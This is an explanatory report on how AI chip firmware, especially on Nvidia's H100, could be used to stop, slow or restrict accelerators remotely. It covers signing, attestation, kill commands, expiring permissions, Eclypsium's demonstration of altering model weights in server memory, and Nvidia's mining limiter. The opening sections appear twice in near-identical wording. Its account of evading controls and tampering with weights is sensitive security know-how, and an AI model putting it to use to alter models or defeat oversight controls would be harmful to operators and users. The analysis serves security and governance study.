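# Remote control of AI chips through firmware updates

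## Firmware in an AI chip and who controls its updates

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic that neural networks use, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. The best-known accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed to draw images. Nvidia's H100, a typical GPU accelerator, has many arithmetic units working in parallel and fast memory in the same package.

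Firmware is code that runs on small processors inside a device and controls its hardware. An AI chip's arithmetic units depend on it to start the memory in the right order, set a clock speed the chip can sustain without overheating, match the voltage to that speed, open links to neighbouring chips, and restart parts that hang. Makers run these tasks as programs on small general-purpose processors because they couldn't correct mistakes in permanent circuits after manufacture. They can replace firmware even after sale, so an accelerator bought two years ago may behave differently today with the same circuits.

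According to RISC-V International's *How NVIDIA Shipped One Billion RISC-V Cores In 2024* (2025), a typical Nvidia chip has between 10 and 40 of these small processors, which handle jobs such as power management, memory control, chip-to-chip connections and security. The most important is the GPU System Processor (GSP), which has access to everything in the GPU. AMD GPUs divide the work in a similar way. Linux kernel documentation describes one processor that validates and loads firmware for the other blocks, and another that manages clocks, voltages and power.

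### Drivers, settings and fuses

A chip's owner usually deals with its firmware through the driver, the software on the host computer that operates the chip. Nvidia's driver used to write directly to the chip's control registers, the small storage cells whose contents control its circuits. With a GSP in place, the driver sends a higher-level command, and the GSP's firmware translates it into register changes.

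The driver also delivers that firmware. Nvidia's *GSP Firmware*, a chapter of the Linux driver's manual, lists the firmware files that come with the driver, which GPUs from the 2018 Turing generation onwards use by default. An owner who installs a new driver to fix a bug therefore usually installs new GSP firmware too. The manual describes a switch that turns off the GSP firmware, but this only moves the GSP's work back into Nvidia's driver, and the other controllers still run their own firmware.

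The chip also has settings that its owner can change. According to Nvidia's documentation, its management tool lets an administrator lock the clock speed, turn memory error correction on or off, reset the GPU and cap its power draw in watts. The cap must fall between a minimum and a maximum set by the maker, which the tool reports but has no option to change.

The Linux kernel document *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes a set of "knobs" on recent Nvidia GPUs that software can change without a firmware update. They cover memory error correction, NVLink (Nvidia's connection between GPUs) and confidential computing, a mode that protects a customer's data even from whoever operates the server. Each knob has a current value and a stored value for later start-ups. Changing a setting can therefore change how a chip behaves without new firmware, provided the installed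 firmware already contains the new behaviour.

A fuse is a tiny on-chip element that can be set once and never unset. Nvidia burns a unique private key into fuses in every H100, which lets each chip prove its identity. Fuses can also serve as a counter. Espressif's *Flash Encryption* describes a seven-bit fuse counter in the ESP32, a small wireless chip unrelated to AI. The chip treats its stored program as encrypted if an odd number of bits is set and as unencrypted if the number is even. Each switch between the two uses up another bit, so no more switches are possible once all seven are set.

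Rollback protection, which stops a chip from running firmware older than a set version, also requires a one-way counter. Once the maker raises the counter, the owner cannot go back to the older firmware.

### Signing and encryption

Signing an update is different from encrypting it, though people often confuse the two. Suppose an update consists of the single line "run no faster than 1,500 MHz." To sign it, the maker computes a short digest of the line and processes the digest with a secret number, the signing key, to produce a signature. The chip can check the signature with a matching public number, which can't be used to produce new signatures. Anyone can read the line, because signing doesn't encrypt it. But if the owner changes 1,500 to 1,900, the digest changes, the signature no longer matches, and the chip refuses the update.

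If the same line is encrypted but unsigned, the owner sees scrambled bytes and cannot learn that they contain a speed limit, but the chip cannot verify where the bytes came from. Espressif allows this on its ESP32 chip, where encryption can be turned on without secure boot (a start-up sequence in which the device checks each piece of code before running it). In the ESP32's development mode, someone with access to the device can load their own unencrypted firmware, and the chip will encrypt it on arrival. Because encryption alone does little to keep out new firmware, Espressif recommends turning on both encryption and secure boot.

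Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have authenticated their firmware since the Volta generation of 2017, and Nvidia lists encrypted firmware among the features it added later, with the Turing and Ampere generations. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the GPU now boots only firmware that Nvidia has signed, and the hardware blocks any change to the loaded code until the next reset.

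Unencrypted firmware can still be very hard to understand, because the owner gets machine code without the source code that the maker's engineers built it from. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, tried to work out how the H100's security functions fit together. They could not observe the controllers directly, so they inferred each one's job from its traffic with Nvidia's software and checked the results against Nvidia's patents. Some parts of the design still remained unclear.

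A signature shows who approved a piece of code and that nobody has altered it since, but not what the code does. The check that blocks a criminal's firmware also blocks any firmware the chip's owner might write to replace the maker's. I think most of the disagreement about remote control of AI chips stems from this.

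## Firmware in an AI chip and who controls its updates

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic in neural networks, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. The best-known accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies first designed to draw images. Nvidia's H100, a typical example, has many arithmetic units working in parallel and fast memory in the same package.

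The arithmetic units in an AI chip depend on other parts of the chip to work. The memory has to start up correctly, the clock has to run at a speed the chip can sustain without overheating, and the voltage has to suit that speed. Links to neighbouring chips have to open, and parts that hang have to restart. If a maker wired all of this permanently into circuits, it could never correct a mistake after manufacture. Makers therefore put small general-purpose processors on the chip to run firmware, which is code that runs inside a device and controls its hardware. The maker can replace firmware after sale, so an accelerator bought two years ago may behave differently today even though its circuits haven't changed.

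According to RISC-V International's *How NVIDIA Shipped One Billion RISC-V Cores In 2024* (2025), a typical Nvidia chip has between 10 and 40 of these small processors, which handle jobs such as power management, memory control, chip-to-chip connections and security. The most important is the GPU System Processor (GSP), which has full access to everything in the GPU. AMD divides the work similarly on its GPUs. Linux kernel documentation describes one processor that validates and loads firmware for the other blocks, and another that manages clocks, voltages and power.

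### Drivers, settings and fuses

The owner of a chip usually deals with its firmware through the driver, the software on the host computer that operates the chip. Nvidia's driver used to write directly to the chip's control registers, small storage cells whose contents determine what its circuits do. On chips with a GPU System Processor (GSP), the driver instead sends higher-level commands, which the GSP's firmware translates into register changes.

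The driver also delivers that firmware. *GSP Firmware*, a chapter of Nvidia's Linux driver manual, lists the firmware files that come with the driver, which GPUs from the 2018 Turing generation onwards use by default. An owner who installs a new driver to fix a bug therefore usually installs new GSP firmware too. The manual describes a setting that disables the GSP firmware, but this only moves the work back into Nvidia's driver, and the other controllers still run their own firmware.

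An AI chip also has settings that its owner can change. According to Nvidia's documentation, its management tool lets an administrator lock the clock speed, turn memory error correction on or off, reset the GPU and cap its power draw in watts. The cap must fall between a minimum and a maximum set by the maker, which the tool reports but has no option to change.

*FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes "knobs" on recent Nvidia GPUs, which are settings that software can change without a firmware update. They cover memory error correction, NVLink (Nvidia's connection between GPUs) and confidential computing, a mode that protects a customer's data even from whoever operates the server. Each knob has a current value and a stored value for later start-ups. Changing a setting can therefore change how a chip behaves without new firmware,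 provided the installed firmware already contains the new behaviour.

A fuse is a tiny on-chip element that can be set once and never unset. Nvidia burns a different private identity key into the fuses of every H100, which lets each chip prove which chip it is. Fuses can also serve as a counter. Espressif's *Flash Encryption* describes a seven-bit fuse counter in the ESP32, a small wireless chip unrelated to AI. The chip treats its stored program as encrypted if an odd number of bits is set, and as plain if the number is even. Each switch between the two uses up another bit, until none are left.

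A maker also needs a one-way counter for rollback protection, which stops a chip from running firmware older than a set version. Once the maker raises the counter, an owner who preferred the old firmware cannot go back to it.

### Signing and encryption

Suppose an update consists of one line that limits the chip to 1,500 MHz. To sign it, the maker computes a short digest of the line and processes that digest with a secret number, the signing key. The chip can check the resulting signature with a matching public number, which cannot be used to produce new signatures. Anyone can read the line, but if the owner changes 1,500 to 1,900, the digest changes, the signature no longer matches, and the chip refuses the update.

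If the same line is encrypted but unsigned, the owner sees only scrambled bytes and cannot learn that they contain a speed limit, but the chip cannot verify where the bytes came from. Espressif allows this on its ESP32 chip, where encryption can be used without secure boot (a start-up sequence in which the device checks each piece of code before running it). In the ESP32's development mode, someone with access to the device can load their own unencrypted firmware, and the chip will encrypt it on arrival. Encryption alone therefore does little to keep out new firmware, and Espressif recommends turning on secure boot as well.

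Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have authenticated their firmware since the Volta generation of 2017, and Nvidia lists encrypted firmware among the features it added with the Turing and Ampere generations that followed. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the GPU currently boots only firmware that Nvidia has signed, and the hardware blocks any change to the loaded code until the next reset.

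Unencrypted firmware can still be very hard to understand, because the owner gets machine code without the source code. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, tried to reconstruct how the H100's security functions fit together. They could not observe the controllers directly, so they inferred each one's job from its traffic with Nvidia's software and checked the result against Nvidia's patents. Some of the design remained unclear even then.

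A signature shows who approved a piece of code and that nobody has altered it since, but not what the code does. The check that blocks a criminal's firmware also blocks any firmware the chip's owner might write to replace the maker's.

### Three forms of control

Anyone who can make a chip accept new firmware could use that firmware to limit or stop the chip in three ways. All three are technically possible, but showing that anyone has built or used one requires separate evidence.

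The simplest method of remote control is a command sent over a connection, which tells firmware that already contains the function to slow the chip or switch it off. AI chips generally have no internet connection of their own, so the command has to pass through the owner's equipment. It can go through either the host computer or the server's management controller, a small separate computer that administrators use for remote maintenance. Nvidia's confidential computing mode can be switched on or off through either route. Disconnecting the server from outside networks therefore blocks the command, unless someone carries it into the building or already has access from inside.

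Isolating a chip from the network also blocks messages its owner would want. Nvidia's customers can check attestation reports offline, which are signed statements from the chip about its current firmware and settings. But Nvidia warns that an offline check may rely on outdated data about which certificates the company has withdrawn.

Firmware can contain a planted condition that changes the chip's behaviour without any outside message. The condition might be a date, a place or a number of hours in use. Hours of use are easy to test, because firmware can count clock ticks and save the total in storage that survives a restart. A date is harder to test if the chip has no clock that keeps running without power, because the chip must then get the time from the host, which the owner controls. Firmware can also use the identity key in the fuses to check whether it is running on a particular chip,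 so a maker could send every customer the same signed file and have it act on only one customer's chip. Isolating the chip from networks does not prevent any of these tests if the condition was already in the firmware or arrived later in an update on a memory stick.

Location is awkward for a chip to test. A chip with no satellite receiver has to infer its position from something outside it, such as how long messages take to travel to and from servers at known locations. That requires a connection, so a location test will mostly fail on an isolated chip. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) nevertheless lists adding geolocation to AI chips by firmware upgrade as a "tame" problem, meaning a technical one with clear criteria for success.

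Remote control can also take the form of a permission that expires unless someone renews it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a report on hardware for verifying commitments about AI development, suggests that modified firmware could make existing accelerators need occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator. Petrie and Aarne had not built such firmware and say only that it may be possible.

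A chip controlled by a shutdown command keeps running if the command never arrives, but a chip with an expiring permission stops unless the permission is renewed. The owner can't keep it running by disconnecting it, because it still needs renewals. The controller doesn't need a live connection either, because someone can deliver a renewal by hand as a small signed file. The scheme does have to block two easy evasions. An owner who can reset the chip's record of elapsed time can keep the permission from ever expiring, and an owner who can reinstall the earlier firmware can remove the check altogether. Rollback protection prevents that reinstallation.

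### Existing circuits

A firmware update could cripple an AI chip without any hidden component. The chip's controllers already manage its clock, power, memory and links, and a crippling function could use the same circuits as the function that protects the chip from overheating. A chip could leave the factory exactly as its published design describes and receive the crippling function in an update a year later, which is one reason examining the silicon is not enough to establish whether the chip can be crippled remotely.

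Adding controls through firmware is also much faster than building them into new hardware. Petrie and Aarne estimate that hardware controls would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, counting from when the maker starts work to when the new chips have replaced the old ones in frontier AI development. New firmware can go to chips that are already installed. But it is exposed to any weaknesses those chips have, and on some devices a physical attack can defeat the signature check.

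Firmware can use only the circuits already in a chip, so it cannot add a radio, a satellite receiver or a sensor. It can add a major function after sale if the chip has the necessary circuits. Nvidia's H100 gained confidential computing this way, using encryption circuits that were already in the chip. The H100 reached the market in late 2022, but software support for confidential computing came only in July 2023, as Edgeless Systems points out. Nvidia wrote new firmware for the purpose and has continued to revise it. The first release required version 96.00.5E.00.01 or later of the H100's board firmware, and Nvidia's later release notes specify the 96.00.D9 series.

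A chip with no radio can still pass data to the host computer, which usually has a network card, so this limit is a bit less strict than it sounds.

### Who could be in control

A chip checks that a firmware update was signed with the right key, but any of several parties could have used that key. The most obvious is the chip's maker, which has the source code, the signing key and a delivery channel that customers already trust.

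A government could compel the maker to issue a firmware update, perhaps under an order that the maker is forbidden to disclose. The update would carry a genuine signature and could be included in an ordinary driver release, so the owner would have no technical means of distinguishing it from any other update.

An insider could hide code in a legitimate release, and the colleagues who sign it would not know the code was there. An insider could also misuse access to the signing system.

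A thief with a copy of the signing key can sign anything, but still has to write working firmware for hardware whose internals Nvidia has mostly not published, and then get it onto the machine. Someone who has broken into the data centre may be able to load it. Gu and colleagues include attackers who control the host and can load firmware onto the GPU among the threats that the H100's confidential mode is meant to withstand. The signature check is the defence against these attackers, and a stolen key would defeat that check. Nvidia's chips support revoking firmware, but a revocation helps only once it reaches the chip.

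Petrie and Aarne note that several companies make the components on each accelerator, so a firmware change might not need the main designer's help.

The owner's main power over updates is to refuse them. A chip that gets no updates keeps running its existing firmware, with its known bugs and any condition or expiry date built in from the start.

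## How an Nvidia H100 starts and accepts new firmware

An H100 does not permanently store the firmware for its main control processor, the GSP, so the driver supplies the firmware each time it starts the GPU. Before the firmware can run, it must pass a series of checks that begin in read-only memory.

### From power-on to a running GPU

The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) is a small security controller inside the GPU. According to Linux kernel documentation, it starts as soon as the GPU has power, without waiting for the server's main processor. Its first instructions come from read-only memory, which is the GPU's root of trust, the unchangeable part where secure boot begins. Neither Nvidia nor an attacker can rewrite this memory after manufacture, so a mistake in it would stay in every H100 already sold.

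The FSP also has replaceable firmware, which the read-only code checks before running. On some boards a separate chip, Microchip's CEC1736, checks the same firmware. Gu and colleagues learned this from an Nvidia engineer's post on the company's developer forum. The FSP finishes this part of the start-up before the driver loads.

The driver then unpacks two firmware images from its own files: a loader called the FMC, and GSP-RM, the GSP's main firmware. It puts both in the server's ordinary memory, where other privileged software could read or change them. It then sends the FSP a message containing the locations of the FMC and of the GSP's start-up settings, a 384-bit digest of the FMC, a public key about 3,000 bits long, and Nvidia's signature.

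The FSP makes its own copy of the FMC before verifying the signature. If it checked the image in the server's memory instead, an attacker could swap in different code after the check and before the FMC ran.

An attacker could also sign a different image with their own key and send it with the matching public key. To catch this, the FSP needs an independent way to check that the public key is Nvidia's. Chips commonly store a digest of the correct key in read-only memory or fuses for this purpose, but the kernel documentation doesn't describe the H100's method.

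The FSP starts the FMC only if the signature is valid; otherwise, the driver gets an error. Once started, the FMC sets aside the amount of GPU memory that the driver has calculated for GSP-RM, copies GSP-RM into it, checks that Nvidia signed the code and that nobody has changed it, and points the GSP to the first instruction.

On Ampere GPUs, the generation before the H100's, the driver had to extract code from the board's firmware and run it in stages on two of the GPU's controllers before GSP-RM could start. On the H100, the driver sends one message and waits for the reply. This leaves fewer steps for an attacker on the server to interfere with, but also fewer for the owner to observe.

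All the checks described so far are signature checks. The kernel documentation on the H100's start-up doesn't specify which images Nvidia also encrypts. An owner who wanted to study GSP-RM would first have to find out whether it is encrypted.

### New firmware through a new driver

The driver includes the GSP's firmware, so a driver update can replace that firmware without permanently changing the GPU. The new firmware takes effect the next time the driver starts the chip. Reinstalling the old driver restores the old firmware, unless rollback protection blocks it.

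In the test server that Gu and colleagues used, for example, all the H100s had the same version of the board firmware. The researchers attached a GPU to one of two virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on a real one. One virtual machine had version 550.54.15 of Nvidia's driver and the other had version 570.86.15, so the code running on the GSP would have depended on which virtual machine had the GPU.

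A cloud customer who rents a whole H100 and runs the driver inside a virtual machine can choose the chip's GSP firmware, but only from versions that Nvidia has signed.

Changing or replacing the driver doesn't get around the signature check. Nvidia publishes the source code of part of its Linux driver, and Linux has a separate open-source driver for these GPUs, nova-core, whose start-up sequence is described in the kernel documentation. Anyone can modify either driver, but both must send the FSP an image with a valid signature, and the open driver code covers only how that image reaches the chip.

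The firmware stored on the board has to be updated separately, because the driver doesn't supply it at each start. If an intruder overwrites it with altered code, secure boot should prevent the GPU from running that code, but the card may not start at all if that was its only stored copy.

### Settings stored on the card

The FSP also handles the knobs, Nvidia's settings for features such as memory error correction and NVLink. Each knob has an identifying number and a 16-bit value. Software on the server reads or changes the value by sending the FSP a message.

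In one example from the Linux kernel documentation, a knob controls whether the GPU runs in a mode that lets several virtual machines share it. Nova-core reads this knob before it loads any firmware, because the setting determines which mode the GPU should start in.

The card stores a knob's value in a small permanent memory and applies it from the next start. The confidential computing setting works this way too, and Gu and colleagues note that a change to it takes effect only after the GPU resets. In a data centre that seldom restarts its machines, a changed setting could therefore go unnoticed for weeks. Monitoring the server's operating system may not catch the change, because it can also come through the management controller.

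Changing a setting could be quite disruptive. Companies split large AI models across many GPUs that constantly exchange results, so a setting that disabled the links between them could make a cluster useless for such a model even if every GPU still worked. The kernel documentation mentions NVLink configuration as an example of a knob, but doesn't list its possible values or all the other knobs.

### Reconstructing the system from outside

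Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University investigated whether the H100's confidential computing mode protects customers' data. They weren't looking for remote controls, but they had to work out what Nvidia's closed firmware was doing, and an owner looking for a hidden function would have to do the same.

They met three obstacles. First, Nvidia had published overviews of the system but few specifications, and its diagrams showed the main controllers without fully explaining what they did. The company's patents gave more detail, but in language broad enough to cover many possible designs. Second, most of the relevant code was closed, either inside the GPU or available only as compiled programs. Third, the system was very complex, because Nvidia had added its new protections to older components that moved data in several different ways.

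The researchers therefore worked mostly at the boundary between the server and the GPU. They added logging to Nvidia's open-source drivers to trace each request to the controller that handled it. For the closed parts of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on GPUs, they loaded modified libraries that let them observe events indirectly. They also intercepted the start-up sequence.

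Gu and colleagues decoded 1,588 types of command in the traffic between the driver and the GSP. In confidential mode, the contents of these commands are encrypted, but much of the accompanying information is not. They found that someone controlling the server might be able to reorder, repeat or omit commands, and reported this to Nvidia along with their other findings.

An owner could use similar methods to look for unfamiliar commands arriving at the GPU. This would help somewhat against a remote shutdown command, but much less against a planted condition, which needs no command. A familiar command could also trigger something extra inside the firmware.

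The team also tested how much of the GPU a server can read. The H100's control registers appear to the server as a 16-megabyte window. A program read the whole window once in normal mode and once in confidential mode, four bytes at a time, which took 4,194,304 reads per pass.

| Result of the read | Normal mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
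| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

(The share of zeros in normal mode is what remains after subtracting the other two results.)

About 333,000 locations returned a nonzero value in normal mode, but only 1,042 did in confidential mode, because a firewall hides most registers from the server. Gu and colleagues could not determine the purpose of every remaining location because Nvidia keeps the register specifications private. They called on the company to explain why these locations have to stay visible.

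When the scan reads a zero, an owner worried about firmware can't tell whether the register is hidden, unused or really set to zero. More importantly, a scan from the server can't measure what the GPU's own firmware can reach, because the firewall controls access from the server and that firmware runs on the other side of it.

Nvidia's own accounts differ on which controller sets up confidential mode and performs attestation. Its engineers said in a talk that the FSP does both, while its patents give those jobs to another controller, SEC2. The point at which the GSP starts SEC2 is hidden inside the chip. The researchers also couldn't determine how well the closed CUDA software protects its own data transfers.

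Gu and colleagues argue that it makes no difference to security whether the FSP or SEC2 does the work, since both are in the part of the system the customer has to trust. That is reasonable for a customer who fears a dishonest cloud company, but an owner who fears an order to Nvidia, or an insider there, would want to examine both controllers.

### What attestation establishes

Attestation is the H100's signed report on its firmware and settings. It relies on the private identity key in the chip's fuses. During start-up, the GPU combines a secret in the fuses with digests of certain firmware to produce an attestation key, and signs a certificate for it with the identity key. If that firmware changes, so does the attestation key.

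The customer's checking software, called a verifier, first confirms that the GPU is a real Nvidia product. According to Gu and colleagues, it checks a chain of five certificates leading from the GPU's attestation certificate to Nvidia's root certificate. The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also checks with an Nvidia server that the company has not revoked any of the certificates.

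The verifier then requests a report from the GPU, which signs it with the attestation key. The report contains 64 measurement records, each with a digest of a component such as a piece of firmware or the chip's configuration. The verifier uses the driver and board firmware versions listed in the report to download Nvidia's matching reference values. It then compares the GPU's measurements with the values that Nvidia allows. A mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.

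This is a strong check against counterfeit GPUs and firmware that an intruder has modified. It gives less assurance to an owner who doesn't fully trust Nvidia, because Nvidia supplies the chip's identity, the firmware and the reference values.

Suppose Nvidia released GSP firmware with hidden code that halved the chip's speed after 20,000 hours of use. Nvidia would publish the firmware's digest as the reference value for the new driver, and an H100 running the firmware would report the same digest. The verifier would correctly pass the GPU, because it checks whether the GPU is running the code Nvidia released and does not examine what that code does.

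An owner who has approved a particular release can still use a pass to confirm, after installation, that the GPU is running that release. The owner has to judge separately whether the release is safe.

Confidential computing also does not guarantee that the GPU will keep working. Gu and colleagues point out that it protects the secrecy and integrity of data but not availability, and that someone who controls the server can interrupt the service at will. Even the H100's most protective mode would therefore offer no guarantee against a function that turned the chip off, whoever had put it there.

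### What firmware at this level could do

Stopping the chip would take very little code. GSP-RM initialises the GPU, and a version that stopped partway through would leave the driver with a GPU it couldn't use. Firmware could also interrupt a running job. According to Gu and colleagues, SEC2 can already trigger a reset that deletes encryption keys and wipes the GPU's memory, which keeps a customer's data from leaking. The same reset during a long training run would destroy any unsaved work on that GPU.

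Slowing the chip would be harder to notice. The firmware could lower the clock speed or delay commands from the driver, and the owner might spend a long time looking for a cooling problem or a software bug. Slowing one GPU slightly could slow a whole cluster, since GPUs working on the same model often have to wait for the slowest one.

Firmware could also allow some kinds of work and refuse others. The H100 already enforces one such rule in confidential mode. Once one of its computing units uses the protected part of the GPU's memory, the chip blocks that unit from all other memory. Nvidia designed this rule to protect customers, but an update could use the chip's controls to impose other restrictions. Some proposals for AI chip licences rely on secure boot to keep such firmware in place.

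To report on its owner, the chip would have to get information out through the server. The GSP constantly exchanges messages with the driver and has its own encryption hardware, so it could send the driver an encrypted report that the owner couldn't read. Some other component would still have to forward the report, and the owner might notice the unexpected network traffic.

The GSP has full access to the GPU, so its firmware could also alter the data that the GPU is processing. Encryption protects a model and its inputs on the way to the H100, but the GPU needs them unencrypted to compute with them, even in confidential mode.

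### Eclypsium's altered answers

A public demonstration from October 2026 gives some idea of what altering a model in memory can achieve. Eclypsium, which sells firmware and hardware security products, changed an AI model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its answers. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) names Nvidia as a partner in the demonstration.

*AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*, by the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026), describes two of the results: the altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan, and it advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking care immediately. The attack can take less than a minute, and users get no sign that anything has changed.

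According to *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026), Eclypsium's attack requires access to either the server's management controller or its data processing unit (DPU), a component with its own processors that handles networking and storage. The attack does not enter through the firmware inside the GPU, and it works only if certain protections are off. An attacker with access to the DPU can then read and change code and data in the server's memory.

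Checking the model's files before loading them doesn't prevent this, because an attacker can change the copy in memory afterwards. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes Eclypsium's report on the "integrity gap" between the files an operator has verified and the model producing answers. The H100's start-up checks have a similar limit, since they establish which firmware the chip loaded but don't check a customer's model for later changes.

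The two altered answers were easy to recognise as wrong or suspicious once someone knew to look. Smaller changes might be worse. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, quotes Eclypsium's warning that an altered model could write code with weaker security checks or choose an unsafe software component. A programmer could easily mistake either for an ordinary model error. Geller also reports that the easiest target is the host machine, including its operating system and graphics drivers. An attacker who can get in there has little reason to write GPU firmware.

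Nvidia's spokesperson replied that the industry already knew about such hypothetical scenarios and that strong memory-access protections effectively block this route, as 何 reports. This fits Eclypsium's result, because the attack works only when those protections are disabled. The remaining risk depends largely on how many operators leave them off. Eclypsium points out that the controls' effectiveness depends on how operators configure and use them. Two independent hardware security experts examined the findings at CNN's request and considered them credible, according to Kalaycı.

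Nvidia's answer is much less reassuring about the GPU's own firmware. Memory protections can keep a DPU from accessing a model, but GSP firmware already has access to the memory that holds the weights. Eclypsium's demonstration makes the last step of such an attack more plausible, since changing weights in memory was enough to change the model's answers in a chosen direction, but it doesn't establish that anyone has written GPU firmware to alter a model.

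Getting the same result from a firmware update would be much harder than stopping the chip. The code would have to find the right weights in up to 80 gigabytes of memory on each H100. Its author would need to know in advance which model the customer would run and how the customer's software would arrange it in memory and divide it among several GPUs. That might be feasible for a popular model whose weights anyone can download. For a laboratory's private model, the author would probably need inside information or a way to send the firmware new instructions later. Corrupting weights at random would require none of this knowledge, but the owner would be more likely to notice it.

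## Nvidia's mining limiter: a speed limit set by software

In February 2021 Nvidia announced that its GeForce RTX 3060, a consumer graphics card (GPU) for games, would mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum at about half speed. Until September 2022, people could earn Ethereum's coins by having computers repeat a calculation until one of them found a winning result. Each attempt is called a hash, and miners rate a card in millions of hashes per second (MH/s). GPUs were so good at this that miners were buying them up and gamers struggled to find any.

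According to Nvidia's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, the RTX 3060's drivers would detect "specific attributes" of the Ethereum mining algorithm and cut the mining rate by around 50%. Nvidia also had commercial reasons for the limit, since it was launching a separate line of mining cards at the same time. *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080* (Smith, 2021) points out that keeping gaming cards away from miners would also prevent a glut of used cards when mining collapsed, as had happened in 2018.

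### The handshake

Nvidia said that editing the driver would not remove the limiter. Its spokesperson Brian Del Rizzo said the limit was "not just a driver thing", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia* (2021), and that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware prevented anyone from removing it. In PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*, the company makes a narrower claim, that end users could not remove the limiter from the driver.

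HWCooling's *GeForce RTX 5090 gets Chinese D version, no performance reduction* explains that the driver detected mining and slowed the card, and that the firmware accepted only drivers with the right signature, so an owner couldn't simply delete the detection code. According to Tom's Hardware, the board firmware was also difficult to change because Nvidia had encrypted it. The firmware therefore mainly protected a speed limit that was in the driver.

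### How a limiter can recognise mining

Smith describes Ethereum mining as very distinctive, because memory speed determines how fast it runs and it consists almost entirely of reading from random places in memory. Games and most other programs have a more varied mix of arithmetic and memory use. A driver could measure how busy the memory and the arithmetic units are, and slow the card if the results match mining's usual pattern for long enough. Nvidia hasn't published its test, which may use other measurements.

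A trial before the card's launch suggests that the limiter took some time to detect mining. HotHardware's *Watch NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 3060 Crypto Mining Hash Rate Nerfing In Real-Time* describes a video in which the YouTuber CryptoLeo mined Ethereum on an RTX 3060. The card began at about 41.5 MH/s, fell to 36.7 and then 33, and settled at around 26. CryptoLeo had not installed a driver for the RTX 3060, so HotHardware concluded that the detection was in the board firmware. A driver Nvidia released the following month made this unlikely.

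The limiter also looked for indirect signs of mining. *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* (Smith, 2021) lists a very narrow connection to the host computer and the absence of a monitor among these signs. Both are common in mining machines, but neither proves that a GPU is mining. GPUs in AI servers, for example, usually have no monitor either.

CryptoLeo found that, even with the limiter, the RTX 3060 mined several currencies other than Ethereum at full speed and could earn about $6.50 a day from two of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Despite Nvidia's Anti-Mining Lock, RTX 3060 Can Still Earn Up To $7*. In March 2021 an image circulated that seemed to show a hacked limiter. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's unhackable GeForce RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* (2021) reports that the cards in it were only mining Conflux, a currency Nvidia had never limited.

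Tom's Hardware argues that Nvidia would have found it much harder to recognise mining in general, because other mining algorithms can look like machine learning or cryptography. A broader test would therefore have risked slowing customers who weren't mining. Nvidia's narrower test seems to have avoided that problem, as Smith had not seen it affect any other use of the RTX 3060.

Ethereum mining was easy to target because every miner ran the same fixed algorithm. Slowing the training of large AI models without also slowing scientific simulations would be harder, since both can involve a lot of matrix multiplication and developers can rewrite their training programs.

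### A driver released by mistake

The protection lasted less than a month. In March 2021 Nvidia gave developers and members of Microsoft's Windows testing programme a test driver, version 470.05, that lacked part of the limiter. Nvidia withdrew it, saying the driver had "inadvertently included code used for internal development", as Smith reports in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (2021).

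Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining* describes a test in which only the driver changed. An RTX 3060 mined Ethereum at just under 22 MH/s with driver 461.72 and just under 42 MH/s with driver 470.05.

The handshake couldn't prevent this, because 470.05 was a real Nvidia driver with a valid signature. It had no expiry date, so owners could keep using it indefinitely. Smith points out that too many people had copies for Nvidia to stop it from spreading. Every earlier RTX 3060 driver had contained the limit, so before 470.05 owners couldn't remove it by installing an older version.

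Still, the mistake only partly removed the limiter. The driver was for Windows, while most large mining operations preferred Linux, and some of the indirect checks kept working.

Nvidia responded with a form of rollback protection. In April it released driver 466.27, which updated the limiter, and it required this driver for RTX 3060 cards shipped from mid-May. Smith thinks Nvidia probably set fuses in the new chips so that the chips would reject older board firmware. The newer firmware would then reject older drivers, including 470.05, and the newer drivers would enforce the limit. Cards already sold could still use the faulty driver.

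The hardware site TechPowerUp describes a test of one of the revised cards by another site, Expreview. The card mined at around 21 MH/s from the start, without the earlier version's gradual decline, and ran games just as fast. Nvidia didn't label the revised RTX 3060 differently, so buyers couldn't tell from the box which version they were getting.

The company then extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. It had sold all three without a limit since late 2020, so this time it had the boxes and shop listings marked "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR. Wuebbling states in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that the limit did not apply to cards customers had already bought.

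### The end of the limit

Miners had largely defeated the limiter before Nvidia dropped it. Mining programs first recovered up to 70% of the full rate on LHR cards. Almost a year after the cards appeared, the mining company NiceHash announced that its software could reach 100% on most of them, according to Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock*. The hackers who stole Nvidia's source code in 2022 also demanded that the company remove the limiter, as AleksandarK reports in *Hackers Threaten to Release NVIDIA GPU Drivers Code*.

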